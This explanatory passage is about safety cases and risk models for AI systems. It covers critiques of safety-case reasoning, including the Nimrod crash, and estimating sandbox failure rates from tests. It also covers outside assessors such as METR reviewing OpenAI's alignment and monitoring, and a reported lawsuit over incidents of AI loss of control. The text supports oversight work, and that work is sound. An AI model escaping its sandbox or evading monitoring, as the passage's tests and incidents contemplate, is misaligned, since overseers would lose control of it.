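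Safety researchers have several objections to this kind of argument. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. She recommends that analysts try to show that it is unsafe instead. The standard cautionary example is a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record must be safe.

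A risk model could make this bias worse if readers trust the final number without checking the assumptions behind it. A model of OpenAI's rebuilt package service could have produced a very low risk estimate on 8 July by assuming that the repairs had worked. To guard against this, the company could assign a separate team to challenge the argument, with access to the system and the authority to delay a restart.

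Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) raises a more specific objection to methods that calculate confidence in a whole safety case from confidence in its parts. It found that the proposed methods could give implausible results, and that their supporters had usually tested them only on illustrative examples. Engineers can, however, estimate a sandbox's failure probability by counting failures in tests. A company can use such estimates in a safety case without also attaching a percentage to the claim that the whole case is sound.

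Outside reviewers are getting more of the access they need to challenge a developer's argument. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to some of its models, code, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California sued OpenAI the same month over what it described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control. If the assessors publish how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded, their reports could supply some of the failure probabilities that a risk model needs.
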